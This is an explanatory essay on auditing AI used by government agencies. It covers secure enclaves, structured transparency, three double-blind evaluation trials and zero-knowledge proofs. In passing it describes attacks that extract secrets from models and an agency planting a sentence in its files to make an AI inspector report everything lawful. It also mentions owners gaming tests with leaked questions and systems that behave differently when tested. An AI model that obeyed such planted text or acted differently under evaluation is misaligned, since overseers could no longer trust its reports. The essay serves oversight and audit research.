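Duddu and He (2026) built and tested a version of this in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They ran three small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, in an enclave spanning an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. The models answered questions about a private document, found what several private collections had in common, and used a private database to answer questions. The material came from public test sets, and an automatic tool marked names, places, dates and contact details as the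 secrets to protect.

An enclave does not stop a model from revealing secrets in its answers, so Duddu and He added two defences. First, they trained each model to withhold secrets even while an attacking program altered its internal signals to make it leak them. Second, a separate model, Qwen3-8B, checked every answer and rewrote any that still revealed secret information. The table gives the share of answers that repeated a secret verbatim when the questions were written to extract it. Each range covers the three models.

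| Task | No defence | After training | After training and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private document | 57–100% | 11–18% | 1% |
| Private collections | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Private database | 79–100% | 3–23% | 0–3% |

The undefended results matter as much as the final ones because they show that putting a model in an enclave, without other defences, protects very little from a determined questioner. Training alone made one model worse on the database task, raising leaks from indirect questions, such as requests to describe or spell out a secret, from 61% to 89%. Adding the checker cut them to 5%. The defences usually reduced accuracy only slightly, although one model got noticeably worse at comparing collections.

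The enclave's main attraction is speed. Answering a question about a document took two to three seconds, plus about nine for the check and 29 more if the answer needed rewriting. Duddu and He cite a purely cryptographic method that takes about five minutes to produce a single token from a model of similar size. Databases are harder because the enclave must read every record for each query to hide which ones were relevant. At roughly two to three seconds a record, one pass through the benefits agency's 100,000 claims would take two to four days. Several parties can share a pass, but Duddu and He still call anything larger prohibitive.

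These leakage figures are probably too low. The tests count only secrets that the marking tool recognised, as Duddu and He acknowledge. They also detected paraphrased leaks with another copy of Qwen3-8B, the model that did the filtering, so the judge may well miss the same leaks as the filter. The word-for-word figures avoid this second problem because software can count exact matches. Even a leak rate of 1% gives an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, so Drexler's limit on the number of questions would be needed here too.

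The secrets in these tests were also easy to separate from the answers. For example, a model can say in which century an invasion happened without naming the kingdoms involved. But a government's secret may be the rule itself, in which case any useful answer about the rule reveals part of it.

### Who asks, and who can change the question

More capable AI will probably make the conflict harder unless politicians demand the new kinds of inspection it makes possible. By buying software, an agency can read records at low cost, reduce the number of employees who see what it does, and pass work through long chains of AI agents. An AI inspector that checks only specific questions and then deletes the data it saw requires the agency's consent or a law that compels it. The Dutch government refused even an ordinary audit of SyRI, its welfare fraud detection system.

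Much then depends on who chooses the inspector's questions. The Australian government could have asked whether every Robodebt followed the same averaging rule and received a reassuring yes. Holmes made progress in her inquiry because she could read one document, become suspicious and ask for another. An AI inspector could also follow clues if its instructions allowed it, as in Drexler's sketch, but each further answer would reveal a little more of what the agency wanted to protect. An independent forum should decide when an answer is worth that loss of secrecy, because the agency has a strong incentive to stop the questioning early.

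The AI inspector must also be reliable when one side wants it to fail. Duddu and He mainly tested whether hostile questions could extract secrets, and they measured accuracy on ordinary questions. This leaves largely untested an attack in which an agency hides a sentence in its own files telling the model to report that everything is lawful. The signed record would then certify a wrong answer, because it shows which model read which files but not whether the model was fooled. For now, an answer from such a system is better used as a reason for a human inspector to look further than as a final verdict.

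That would also partly answer an objection from the philosopher John Danaher, whose paper *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. Danaher separates the worry that such systems are hidden from the worry that people can't understand them. He argues that public decisions need human participation and comprehension to be legitimate, even when the algorithm gets better results. A trusted model environment can help with hidden systems, but citizens then have to accept one model they don't understand as a check on another. Danaher considers several ways of adapting, including human review and technology that improves people's own abilities, and doubts that any of them will be enough.

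When the state uses AI to inspect its citizens, the greatest danger is that it will later change what the AI looks for. A police force can't retrain its sniffer dogs overnight to find leaflets, but officials could switch a language model from "bomb plots" to "strike plans" by editing a sentence, then apply the new instruction to years of stored messages. As AI inspection becomes cheaper to run and easier to redirect, the state's original promise about its purpose offers less protection.

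Cryptography can make such a change visible. In Duddu and He's design, each signed record includes a hash of the instructions, so an outside checker who holds the hash of the approved version would notice any edit. If the instructions are secret, though, the checker learns only that they have changed, and a security agency can say it was a routine update. So somebody outside the agency has to be able to read the new instructions and switch the system off. Drexler's revocable permissions would give overseers that power, as long as the government cannot revoke the overseers' authority.

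## Can outsiders audit an AI system they are not allowed to see?

The Dutch government resisted an audit of SyRI, arguing that offenders would adapt once the risk model became known. But an auditor can learn how a model behaves without possessing it, if she can send it questions and get back only the answers she needs. Since 2023 several companies and government institutes have tried this on AI systems. Their trials give a fair idea of what such an audit can find and whom people still have to trust.

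### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory behind these trials. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who should know what and when, and what they may do with the knowledge. An old example is the secret ballot, in which the public learns the true count but only the voter knows how she voted.

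Bluemke and colleagues describe four problems that such rules run into. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can pass it on. The bundling problem is that a useful fact usually comes with others. A woman who shows a barman her driver's licence to prove her age also shows him her height and eye colour. She can't cut out the date of birth, because he needs the rest of the card to know the date is hers. The edit problem is that an auditor cannot tell whether the agency has given her a fairer model than the one it uses. Organisations can deal with all three by appointing a trusted inspector who sees everything and reports only what matters, but this creates the recursive oversight problem, because somebody then has to watch the inspector. Trask and colleagues concede that nobody can truly solve the copy problem, but they think digital tools, combined with legal and social measures,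 can limit the harm.

They divide a solution into five components. The table applies each to the hypothetical benefits agency, whose auditor wants to know whether the fraud model flags similar claims from different neighbourhoods at different rates.

| Component | What it secures | In the agency's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Someone can process information without reading it | The auditor's program runs over all 100,000 claims and the fraud model, and she reads neither |
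| Output privacy | Readers of the result cannot work back to the inputs | The program reports rates only for areas with many claimants, because a rate for a street with one claimant would show whether the agency had flagged her |
| Input verification | Recipients know where the information came from | Each claim carries a signed serial number from the day it arrived, so a missing claim leaves a gap |
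| Output verification | Recipients know that the computation ran as agreed | The auditor gets evidence that the rates came from the approved program, the real model and those claims |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement alone | The agency and the auditor each hold a key, and the program accepts a new question only with both |

An agency that adopted only the two privacy components could produce a reassuring number that outsiders would have no reason to believe. Trask and colleagues warn that some PETs could reduce accountability unless other measures make up for it.

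The framework also doesn't determine the purpose of the audit. Communities will disagree about who should know what, so the 2020 paper covers only how to enforce whatever they decide. The five components don't require the benefits agency to release flag rates by neighbourhood. It could instead release the total number of flags, which would reveal no unfairness. The two keys in the last row protect the auditor from a secret change to her program, but they also let the agency veto every new question she wants to ask.

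### How an enclave audit works

An auditor may also need to keep her tests secret. Suppose she has written 1,000 pairs of invented claims, each pair identical except that one claimant has a foreign-sounding name. If the contractor sees the pairs beforehand, it can adjust the model to score both claims in each pair alike without changing how it treats other claims. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls it a mutual privacy problem when the owner and the evaluator each want to hide something that the other requires.

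Most existing arrangements protect the owner's model but not the evaluator's questions. An evaluator who sends questions through the owner's online interface reveals them all to the owner. This can spoil a test even without bad intent, because the owner may later train a new model on its stored logs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 language models had been trained on leaked test questions. Owners of valuable models rarely hand them over to evaluators. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading company's model simply to keep a test secret.

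Their alternative is to put both secrets into a secure enclave. For the benefits agency, the procedure begins with a mock model that accepts the same kind of claim as the real one but returns made-up scores. The auditor uses it to write and correct her program. One side then rents a machine with an enclave. That side can switch the enclave off, but is not supposed to gain any other advantage from hosting it.

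Both sides now request an attestation from the machine, which is a signed report of the software it has loaded. The chip signs with a private key derived from secret numbers that the chipmaker burned into it, and the chipmaker has published a certificate for the matching public key. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control, and the report lists all of these hashes. Each side checks the signature, compares the hashes with the ones it expects, and confirms that the report contains a random number it has just sent, which rules out an old report.

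A hash can show that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. To let outsiders check that, the developers have to publish source code that always builds into exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the file and compare the hashes, and a single outsider who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The lowest layers inside the chip are closed, so everyone has to trust the chipmaker for those.

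The auditor uploads her invented claims and her program, and the agency uploads the model and the code that runs it, all encrypted. Each side must approve the other's code, which is awkward when the code contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out the sensitive parts, provided software confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an agreed list. The list would allow adding and multiplying, for example, but nothing that can open a network connection.

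Once both sides have approved the program, the enclave runs it, sends the agreed result to whomever they named, and shuts down. The auditor learns how many of her pairs the model scored differently, without ever holding the model or showing the agency her claims. Unlike the trusted model environment described earlier, this arrangement doesn't depend on an AI inspector's judgement, because only the approved program examines the model.

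### Three trials

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, supplied the tools for three trials between 2023 and 2026. Its main product is PySyft, an open-source library that lets one organisation ask to run code on another's data.

The first trial took place under the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, online companies and civil-society organisations formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the French video platform Dailymotion loaded a dataset onto a secure server in 2023. The dataset included details of each video, such as its title and tags, and how strongly the site's algorithm recommended it. Outside researchers received mock data, wrote their code, and proposed to test whether the algorithm gave extra exposure to videos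 with high scores for suggestiveness. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

Because the researchers never saw the underlying data, the project avoided a long legal review. But the result is hard for anyone else to assess, because Dailymotion chose what to upload and could have refused the question, as owners could in all of OpenMined's deployments up to that point. The design did not use an enclave, and Beers and Toner mention a safeguard against owners who delete logs before an audit only as a possible feature of future versions. In the terms of the table above, the trial had input privacy but little input verification. None of this suggests that Dailymotion cheated, but a company that did could have produced the same reassuring finding.

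The second trial used an enclave but no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 test by the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anybody can download, in place of its own model. The institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip in Microsoft's cloud.

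With everyone on the same call, the two organisations took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the evaluation. Moving the files, computing and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial was a rehearsal for the approval process, so it produced no finding about safety. It also left gaps that would matter with real secrets, because Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code and the institute's researchers could see the whole structure of the model. Participants found the technical detail excessive and asked for something simpler, like the padlock icon web browsers show for a secure connection.

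In the third trial, announced in August 2026, both sides contributed material they actually wanted to keep secret. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed before, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the responses from its run. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

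*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". *Double Blind Evals* supports a weaker claim. The engineers could not rebuild Google's software entirely from open components in the time they had, so some of the code that handled the decrypted prompts was neither open to inspection nor limited to the agreed list of functions. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own service signed and checked the attestation report.

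These gaps matter because Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker do not collude against them. AVERI therefore had to rely partly on the good behaviour of the company it was examining, although the trial still made it much harder for the prompts to enter Google's training data by accident.

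The paper demonstrates a method but gives no scores, so it doesn't show how safe the model was. Staff of Google, AVERI and the other participants co-wrote it. The acknowledgements in OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* list Google among PySyft's early funders and supporters, along with the Georgetown research centre where Beers and Toner wrote their account of the earlier trials. The main published accounts of all three trials therefore come from people with some connection to the software.

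### What it costs to run

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that also covers what happens after the audit. The enclave publishes the result in a public log, together with signed hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. When the owner later puts a model into service in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the log and stops if it doesn't match. Each user can then get a signed record that links her question and the answer to the audited model and its score. This prevents an owner from submitting one version for testing and giving the public another, a concern raised by Bucknall and colleagues.

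The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's enclaves. The team gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks and compared the enclave with ordinary machines.

| | Enclave, no graphics chip | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
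| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave made the work 2.2 times as expensive as on a comparable processor, mainly because it needed a larger machine. The lack of a graphics chip added far more to the cost. Schnabl and colleagues report a total overhead of 21.7 times relative to a graphics chip, but that figure compares the two machines without enclaves. At their prices, the full difference is about 48 times. The lower accuracy comes largely from compressing the model to fit.

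Suppose the benefits agency used a language model to write 100 tokens about each of its 100,000 claims. Repeating the work on one machine like the prototype would take 63 days, compared with 14 hours on the graphics chip, but would cost only $580. A simple statistical fraud model would need far less computing.

Newer enclaves can include a graphics chip, as in the trials of 2024 and 2026. Schnabl and colleagues expect this to cut the overhead to about five times. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, citing Nvidia, which makes the chips. Neither figure comes from timing a complete audit of a large model. The biggest models also need many chips working together, and *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that the timing of messages between those chips might reveal something about the model. For a system of the size that a benefits agency is likely to use, though, the human work takes longer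 than the computing. In both enclave trials, most of the time went on agreeing terms and reading code.

Researchers have repeatedly broken the isolation of secure hardware, so an auditor may not want to depend on one manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves and letting readers choose which attestation to believe. This makes a result harder to fake but a leak more likely, because an attacker who breaks any one enclave can read the model and the test.

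### How much an auditor gets to see

A well-protected test can still be shallow if the evaluator has little access to the system. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank, distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access is the lowest level, where the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers, with only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word, and fuller documents about its training and safeguards. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's own test results.

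The AVERI trial was black-box on this scale, because the evaluators sent prompts and graded responses, which is roughly what any customer could have done. The enclave made the test harder to game but did not give the evaluators deeper access to the model.

With black-box access, the benefits agency's auditor could show that the model gives higher risk scores to claimants with foreign-sounding names. If she also had the training data and design documents, she might find that the model learned this from old investigations that had targeted those claimants, and the agency would then know what to fix. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would give evaluators signals from inside a model while keeping the raw weights hidden. The proposal describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but the layer that would extract those signals still needs to be built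 and tested.

RUSI's report has a narrower purpose than its levels might suggest. Google supported the project, and most of the analysis concerns the risks that access creates for developers, such as model theft, and how to control them. The report deliberately leaves out access by government regulators. It describes what an evaluator can look at, but not how confident anyone should be in her conclusions.

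*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies. The dates in the last column are the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What it can establish | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Already |
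| 2, moderate | Months; some internals, logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; whether the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years; all models and training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, tamper-evident logs | Active attempts to deceive the auditors | Perhaps late 2027 |

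The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. Brundage and colleagues say that audits at levels 1 and 2 can detect mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud, because they still rely a good deal on what the company chooses to provide. The AVERI trial, as described in print, covers only part of level 1, since it involved one model and the description mentions no examination of the company's internal decisions. An auditor with the same access to Robodebt could have confirmed that the software divided annual income by 26, but could not have found the legal advice that officials were hiding. Finding it required the kind of authority that the inquiry had, which appears here only at level 3.

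Confidential audits also raise the question of whether the auditor can be trusted. Bluemke and colleagues hope that output verification can solve this recursive oversight problem, because an auditor who learns only the result of a narrow test has little to misuse, and everyone can check that the test ran properly. In the AVERI trial, however, the attestation covered the software that produced the responses but not the grading, which people at AVERI did outside the enclave. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the cryptography whether the graders were too lenient. They could not regrade the responses without seeing both the prompts and the responses, and publishing the prompts would ruin them for future tests.

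To deal with this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Auditors would have to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. These rules are sensible, but Brundage works at AVERI, which would be subject to them and would also benefit from a larger market for audits.

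### What a public agency would need in addition

In all three trials, the system being tested belonged to a private company, and governments took part only as evaluators or supporters. The companies volunteered and could expect some credit for doing so. A government agency that suspects its fraud model is unfair has no such reason to take part.

The first addition is therefore a legal duty to submit to audits, without a veto over the auditors' questions. Beers and Toner argue that now the technology exists, privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer conclusive reasons for owners to refuse researchers, and that legislation should cover owners who still refuse. They cite a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social-media companies to provide data for projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. A similar law for agencies would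 take the second key in the benefits example away from the agency, and legislators would have to decide who holds it instead.

The auditor would also need real decisions. Invented claims show how a model would behave, but she needs the agency's actual files to learn what happened to the people it has harmed. The agency could leave out embarrassing cases if it assembled those files only when the audit began, so it would have to register each decision when it makes it, along with evidence of which model it used. A record like the one in *Attestable Audits* would also help a claimant who wants to appeal. Schnabl and colleagues imagine the operator of a self-driving car proving in court, after an accident, that the car's model had passed an audit. A benefits tribunal could ask an agency for the same proof. Zero-knowledge proofs can provide such evidence without special hardware.

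The audit would have to extend beyond the model. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole organisation by one of its parts an "abstraction error". Even if the benefits agency's fraud model scored every claim consistently, a manager might set the threshold too low, or caseworkers might approve every flag without opening the file. Tests inside an enclave would not detect either problem. The auditor would need records of who made those choices, interviews with staff, and permission to follow up on anything odd.

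Somebody other than the agency should run the enclave and check its attestations, so that the agency isn't in the position Google was in during the AVERI trial. The contractor also has to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, with stricter ones for high-stakes uses such as health and defence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes audits in which the full report goes to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public may get a summary or a redacted text. That suits a company, but an audit of a government agency should hold its managers accountable as well as inform them. The full report should therefore go to a parliamentary committee or a court that can question officials about it, and the public version should at least list the questions the auditor asked and any that the agency would not answer.

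A country that has done all this may find that it needs enclaves less than the trials suggest. A state auditor with legal power to demand documents can read the fraud model in a locked room, and she will usually learn more that way than by testing it without seeing it. Enclaves are more useful to people who will never have that power, such as academics, journalists and claimants' lawyers. If a law obliged the agency to cooperate, a newspaper could use an enclave to run the test with foreign-sounding names on the fraud model without holding the model or any claimant's file.

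## Can an agency prove it followed its rules without revealing the data or the model?

An enclave audit usually tests a model on one occasion, and outsiders have to trust the chip's maker. With zero-knowledge proofs, an agency can attach a proof to every decision it makes, and anyone can check it with ordinary software. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Joshua Kroll and others, explains how a government could use these proofs, and other researchers have since measured how much computation they require. The proofs show only whether the agency did what it had committed to do.

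### Procedural regularity

Kroll and his co-authors want computer systems to guarantee procedural regularity, which means that an agency applies the same rule to everybody and records it before knowing whom it will affect. They trace the idea to the American constitutional principle of due process, under which the state should not design a rule for one person's case. Procedural regularity also requires that anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision, and that no interested party controls any random choice.

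Publishing the code would not prove that an agency followed its rules, because the code shows what the program does but not whether the agency ran it on a particular claim. The agency's log might help, but someone with access can rewrite it. Tests with invented claims reveal little about the claims that nobody tested, and a program may behave differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen designed its engine software to do in emissions tests.

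Random choices need special care. Suppose the benefits agency picks 4,000 of its 5,000 flagged claims by score and the other 1,000 at random, so that a fraudster with a low score can't be sure of escaping. A computer can make millions of draws in minutes, so an official with a grudge against one claimant could repeat the draw until her name came up, then report only the last draw. Nobody outside the agency could tell, because any set of names could come from a fair draw. Kroll and his co-authors therefore want the software to derive all its random choices from one starting number, called a seed. Anyone with the seed can repeat the draw and get the same names. The agency must still be prevented from choosing a seed that gives the names it wants.

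### From commitment to proof

Applied to the benefits agency, the scheme works like this:

1. Before the year starts, the agency computes a commitment to its rule, which consists of the fraud model, the threshold and the method of random selection. It computes another commitment to a secret random number. It publishes both somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or an official gazette.
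2. A claimant writes a short random number of her own on the claim form. The agency commits to the form and to any other data it will use about her.
3. The software combines the agency's secret number, the claimant's number and an identifier that is hard to change, such as her national insurance number, into a seed for her case. It applies the rule, and the agency commits to the result.
4. The agency computes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data with that seed, gives the committed result. It publishes the proof and the commitments in a log.
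5. If she appeals, a court can order the agency to reveal the rule and the data, together with the "opening key" for each commitment. The court then checks that they match what the agency published.

Neither side can rig the draw alone. The agency fixed its number before it saw hers, and she chose hers without knowing the agency's.

With a commitment alone, an agency could commit to gibberish, and nobody would notice until a court asked to see the rule. If the agency must also provide a proof, the deception would come to light at the first decision, because it cannot compute a valid proof from gibberish.

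| Who | What they can check | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | That the agency used the data she supplied, if it gives her the opening key to her own file; that it applied the rule it had fixed in advance | What the rule is, or why it picked her out |
| Public | That every decision in the log has a valid proof under the same committed rule | The rule, and anyone's data or result |
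| Court | All of the above; what the rule says and whether it is lawful; whether the agency altered anything afterwards | Whatever the agency can no longer open |

The public can check only the decisions in the log. An agency could leave decisions out of it, or prove facts about a committed model while using a different one for real decisions. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) calls the second problem the deployment integrity gap. A simple legal rule would help with both problems by giving a decision letter no effect unless it carried the number of a matching log entry. A claimant whose letter had no matching entry would then know at once that something was wrong.

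An agency may also destroy an opening key or say it has lost one. Outsiders would then know that something was wrong, but not whether the agency was careless or was hiding an embarrassing rule. Kroll and his co-authors suggest that an overseer could punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file. American federal courts can already presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to a party that deliberately destroyed it. This presumption matters here because the proofs alone never let a claimant read the rule.

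Fixing the rule in advance protects benefits claimants less than it protects lottery entrants. A lottery's organisers may not know who will enter, but a benefits agency has known many of its claimants for years. It could commit in advance to a rule that gives extra weight to women born in March who live in one postcode. That extra weight might affect only one of 100,000 claims, but the agency would still have applied the same rule to all of them, and every proof that it had done so would be valid.

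The scheme partly addresses this problem, because an agency can also prove facts about the rule itself. It could show that the rule uses certain inputs only for certain purposes, or that the result would have been the same if the claimant's sex had been different. A legislature could require proof that the fraud model never reads a postcode. But someone first has to work out which fact needs proving, and the woman born in March doesn't know what to ask.

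### Checking 300 decisions or proving 100,000

It takes less work for an auditor to pick some decisions at random and rerun the committed rule on them. Suppose the agency departed from its rule in 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions, or 1%. Each file the auditor draws has a 99% chance of following the rule, so the chance that 300 files all follow it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. She therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one departure. The agency must commit to all the files before she draws her sample, since otherwise it could alter the 300 she asks for.

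Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, uses the same mathematics in the other direction, to check whether an AI agent is running the model it declared. If n random checks all pass, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of departures is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is just under 1% for 300 checks. An agency that passes all 300 could therefore still have mistreated nearly 1,000 people out of 100,000.

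Sampling is especially weak against rare, deliberate abuse. If an official bent the rule against ten personal enemies, a check of 300 files would have about a 3% chance of catching him, and the auditor would need to check roughly 26,000 files to raise that chance to 95%. If the agency had to provide a proof for every decision, those ten cases would stand out because it could not produce valid proofs for them. Sampling also requires the auditor to read 300 people's files, unless the agency gives her zero-knowledge proofs instead.

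Whether an agency can feasibly prove every decision depends mainly on the size of its model. Each proof shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a framework that organises such proofs for auditors, and timed it on a workstation with an Apple M4 Pro chip. The last two columns below show their times multiplied by the number of decisions.

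| Model | Parameters | One proof | 300 proofs | 100,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical formula | 110 | 0.61 seconds | 3 minutes | 17 hours |
| Small neural network for credit risk | 7,800 | 0.74 seconds | 4 minutes | 21 hours |
| MobileNet v2, an image classifier, in five sizes | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds | 39 minutes | 9 days |

The credit model is probably the closest to a benefits agency's fraud model. Without proofs, the same machine would score all 100,000 claims in less than a second, so proving makes the work more than 100,000 times slower. But 21 hours of computing a year is very little for a government agency, even with the framework's overhead of about half a second per proof. A newspaper could download the 100,000 proofs, about two gigabytes, and verify them in around four hours.

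The image-classifier figures call for more caution. Scaramuzza and colleagues timed each model size only once. The largest model does about 30 times as much arithmetic as the smallest, but the proving time barely changed because, they explain, the software pads all five computations to the same length. An agency therefore should not assume that a somewhat larger model would also take eight seconds.

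Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs when an auditor asks about a particular decision and wants evidence that others can recheck months later. For systems that make decisions continuously, they prefer enclaves or sampling, with the unsampled decisions tied to a chain of hashes for later spot checks. They found that proving only one decision in 1,000 reduced computing time about 400-fold. However, they tested this on streams of 300 decisions, most of which would contain no proof at that rate. The reduction hardly matters for an agency with a small model that needs only 21 hours of computing time a year.

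Language models, however, are slow to check. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a system called Priveri, which took 22 seconds to produce one checked token from Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. Priveri uses secure multi-party computation and hidden test inputs, which give a statistical guarantee instead of a full proof. At that speed, producing 100 tokens about each of the benefits agency's 100,000 claims would take about seven years. An agency that wants to prove every decision should therefore keep the deciding rule small and use a language model, if at all, only for tasks that don't determine the outcome.

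Two technical details affect how useful a proof is in court. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so engineers have to convert the model first, which can shift results by up to 0.1%. If the agency flags claims that score 0.800 or more, the conversion could wrongly flag a claimant who scored 0.7995. The agency can avoid this by making the converted model its official rule. The proofs in the table also rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk for audits that stay relevant for five to ten years, but a pension dispute can last longer.

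### Proofs about how a model was trained

A proof about a decision doesn't show how the model was trained. Claimants may also want to know which data the contractor says it used to train the model, and whether it did. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system built for such questions.

The developer first commits to the training data. It then computes proofs of the many small corrections that training makes to the model's weights, in an order set by public random numbers, and publishes them with a commitment to the finished weights. This shows that the hidden model came from the hidden data. Afterwards, a user can propose a calculation on the data or the weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. The developer can decline requests that would reveal too much, such as a request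 for the data themselves.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on MobileNet v2 and on a small system that recommends films. Proving one training step for a single image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the numerical precision. The film system needed 3 to 24 seconds per example. Verifying a proof took about a hundredth of a second. They estimated the cost of several audits from the prices of rented computers:

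| Question | Test material | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system rank an item lower than its own scores imply? | Film ratings, 600 samples | $0.42 |
| The same question, answered more precisely | Film ratings, 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Do the training data contain copyrighted images, or too few from some group? | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the inputs or settings changed? | Film ratings | $8,456 |

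The low figures are somewhat misleading. The last audit costs so much because the developer must prove the training twice, which suggests that proving it once costs about $4,200. A 42-cent audit of the same system also relies on that proof, although many audits can share it. The group audit used data about flowers, so it tested cost and could not have found discrimination.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture (how its parts are arranged) but not its weights. It also cannot detect whether anyone tampered with the training data before committing to them. If a contractor had already deleted the records of every investigation that cleared a migrant family, ZkAudit would still prove that the model was trained correctly on the remaining records.

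Some systems are built to certify fairness. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which lets a developer prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints without revealing the tree or the data. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), another system, OATH, certifies that decisions are fair while protecting the model and users' data. For both kinds of certificate, someone has to choose a mathematical definition of fairness.

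The survey describes proofs of training as a field just beginning to produce formal definitions and prototypes. Researchers are already attempting proofs for much larger models, including large language models in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). For now, a benefits agency could get a proof for a small fraud-detection model more easily than for a chatbot.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a clerk types a claimant's income as £2,000 instead of £20,000. The agency commits to the wrong figure, applies its rule correctly and publishes a valid proof. The public cannot find the mistake, but the claimant can if she is allowed to see her own file.

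It would help if the employer signed the income figure, because the proof could then also show where the figure came from. But the employer could still sign a false figure. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that AI agents be required to collect signed statements from several independent bodies before taking any high-risk action. He accepts that signatures don't show that the signed facts are true.

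A valid proof doesn't make the rule lawful. Robodebt's averaging rule was unlawful, but the agency could have proved that it applied the rule correctly. Kroll and his co-authors say that proving a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is lawful or good policy. Kim (2017) replied to them in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. A model that learned from biased investigations can consistently repeat their bias. A model may also contain hidden behaviour that its examiners cannot find, and a proof that the agency ran the committed model would still be valid.

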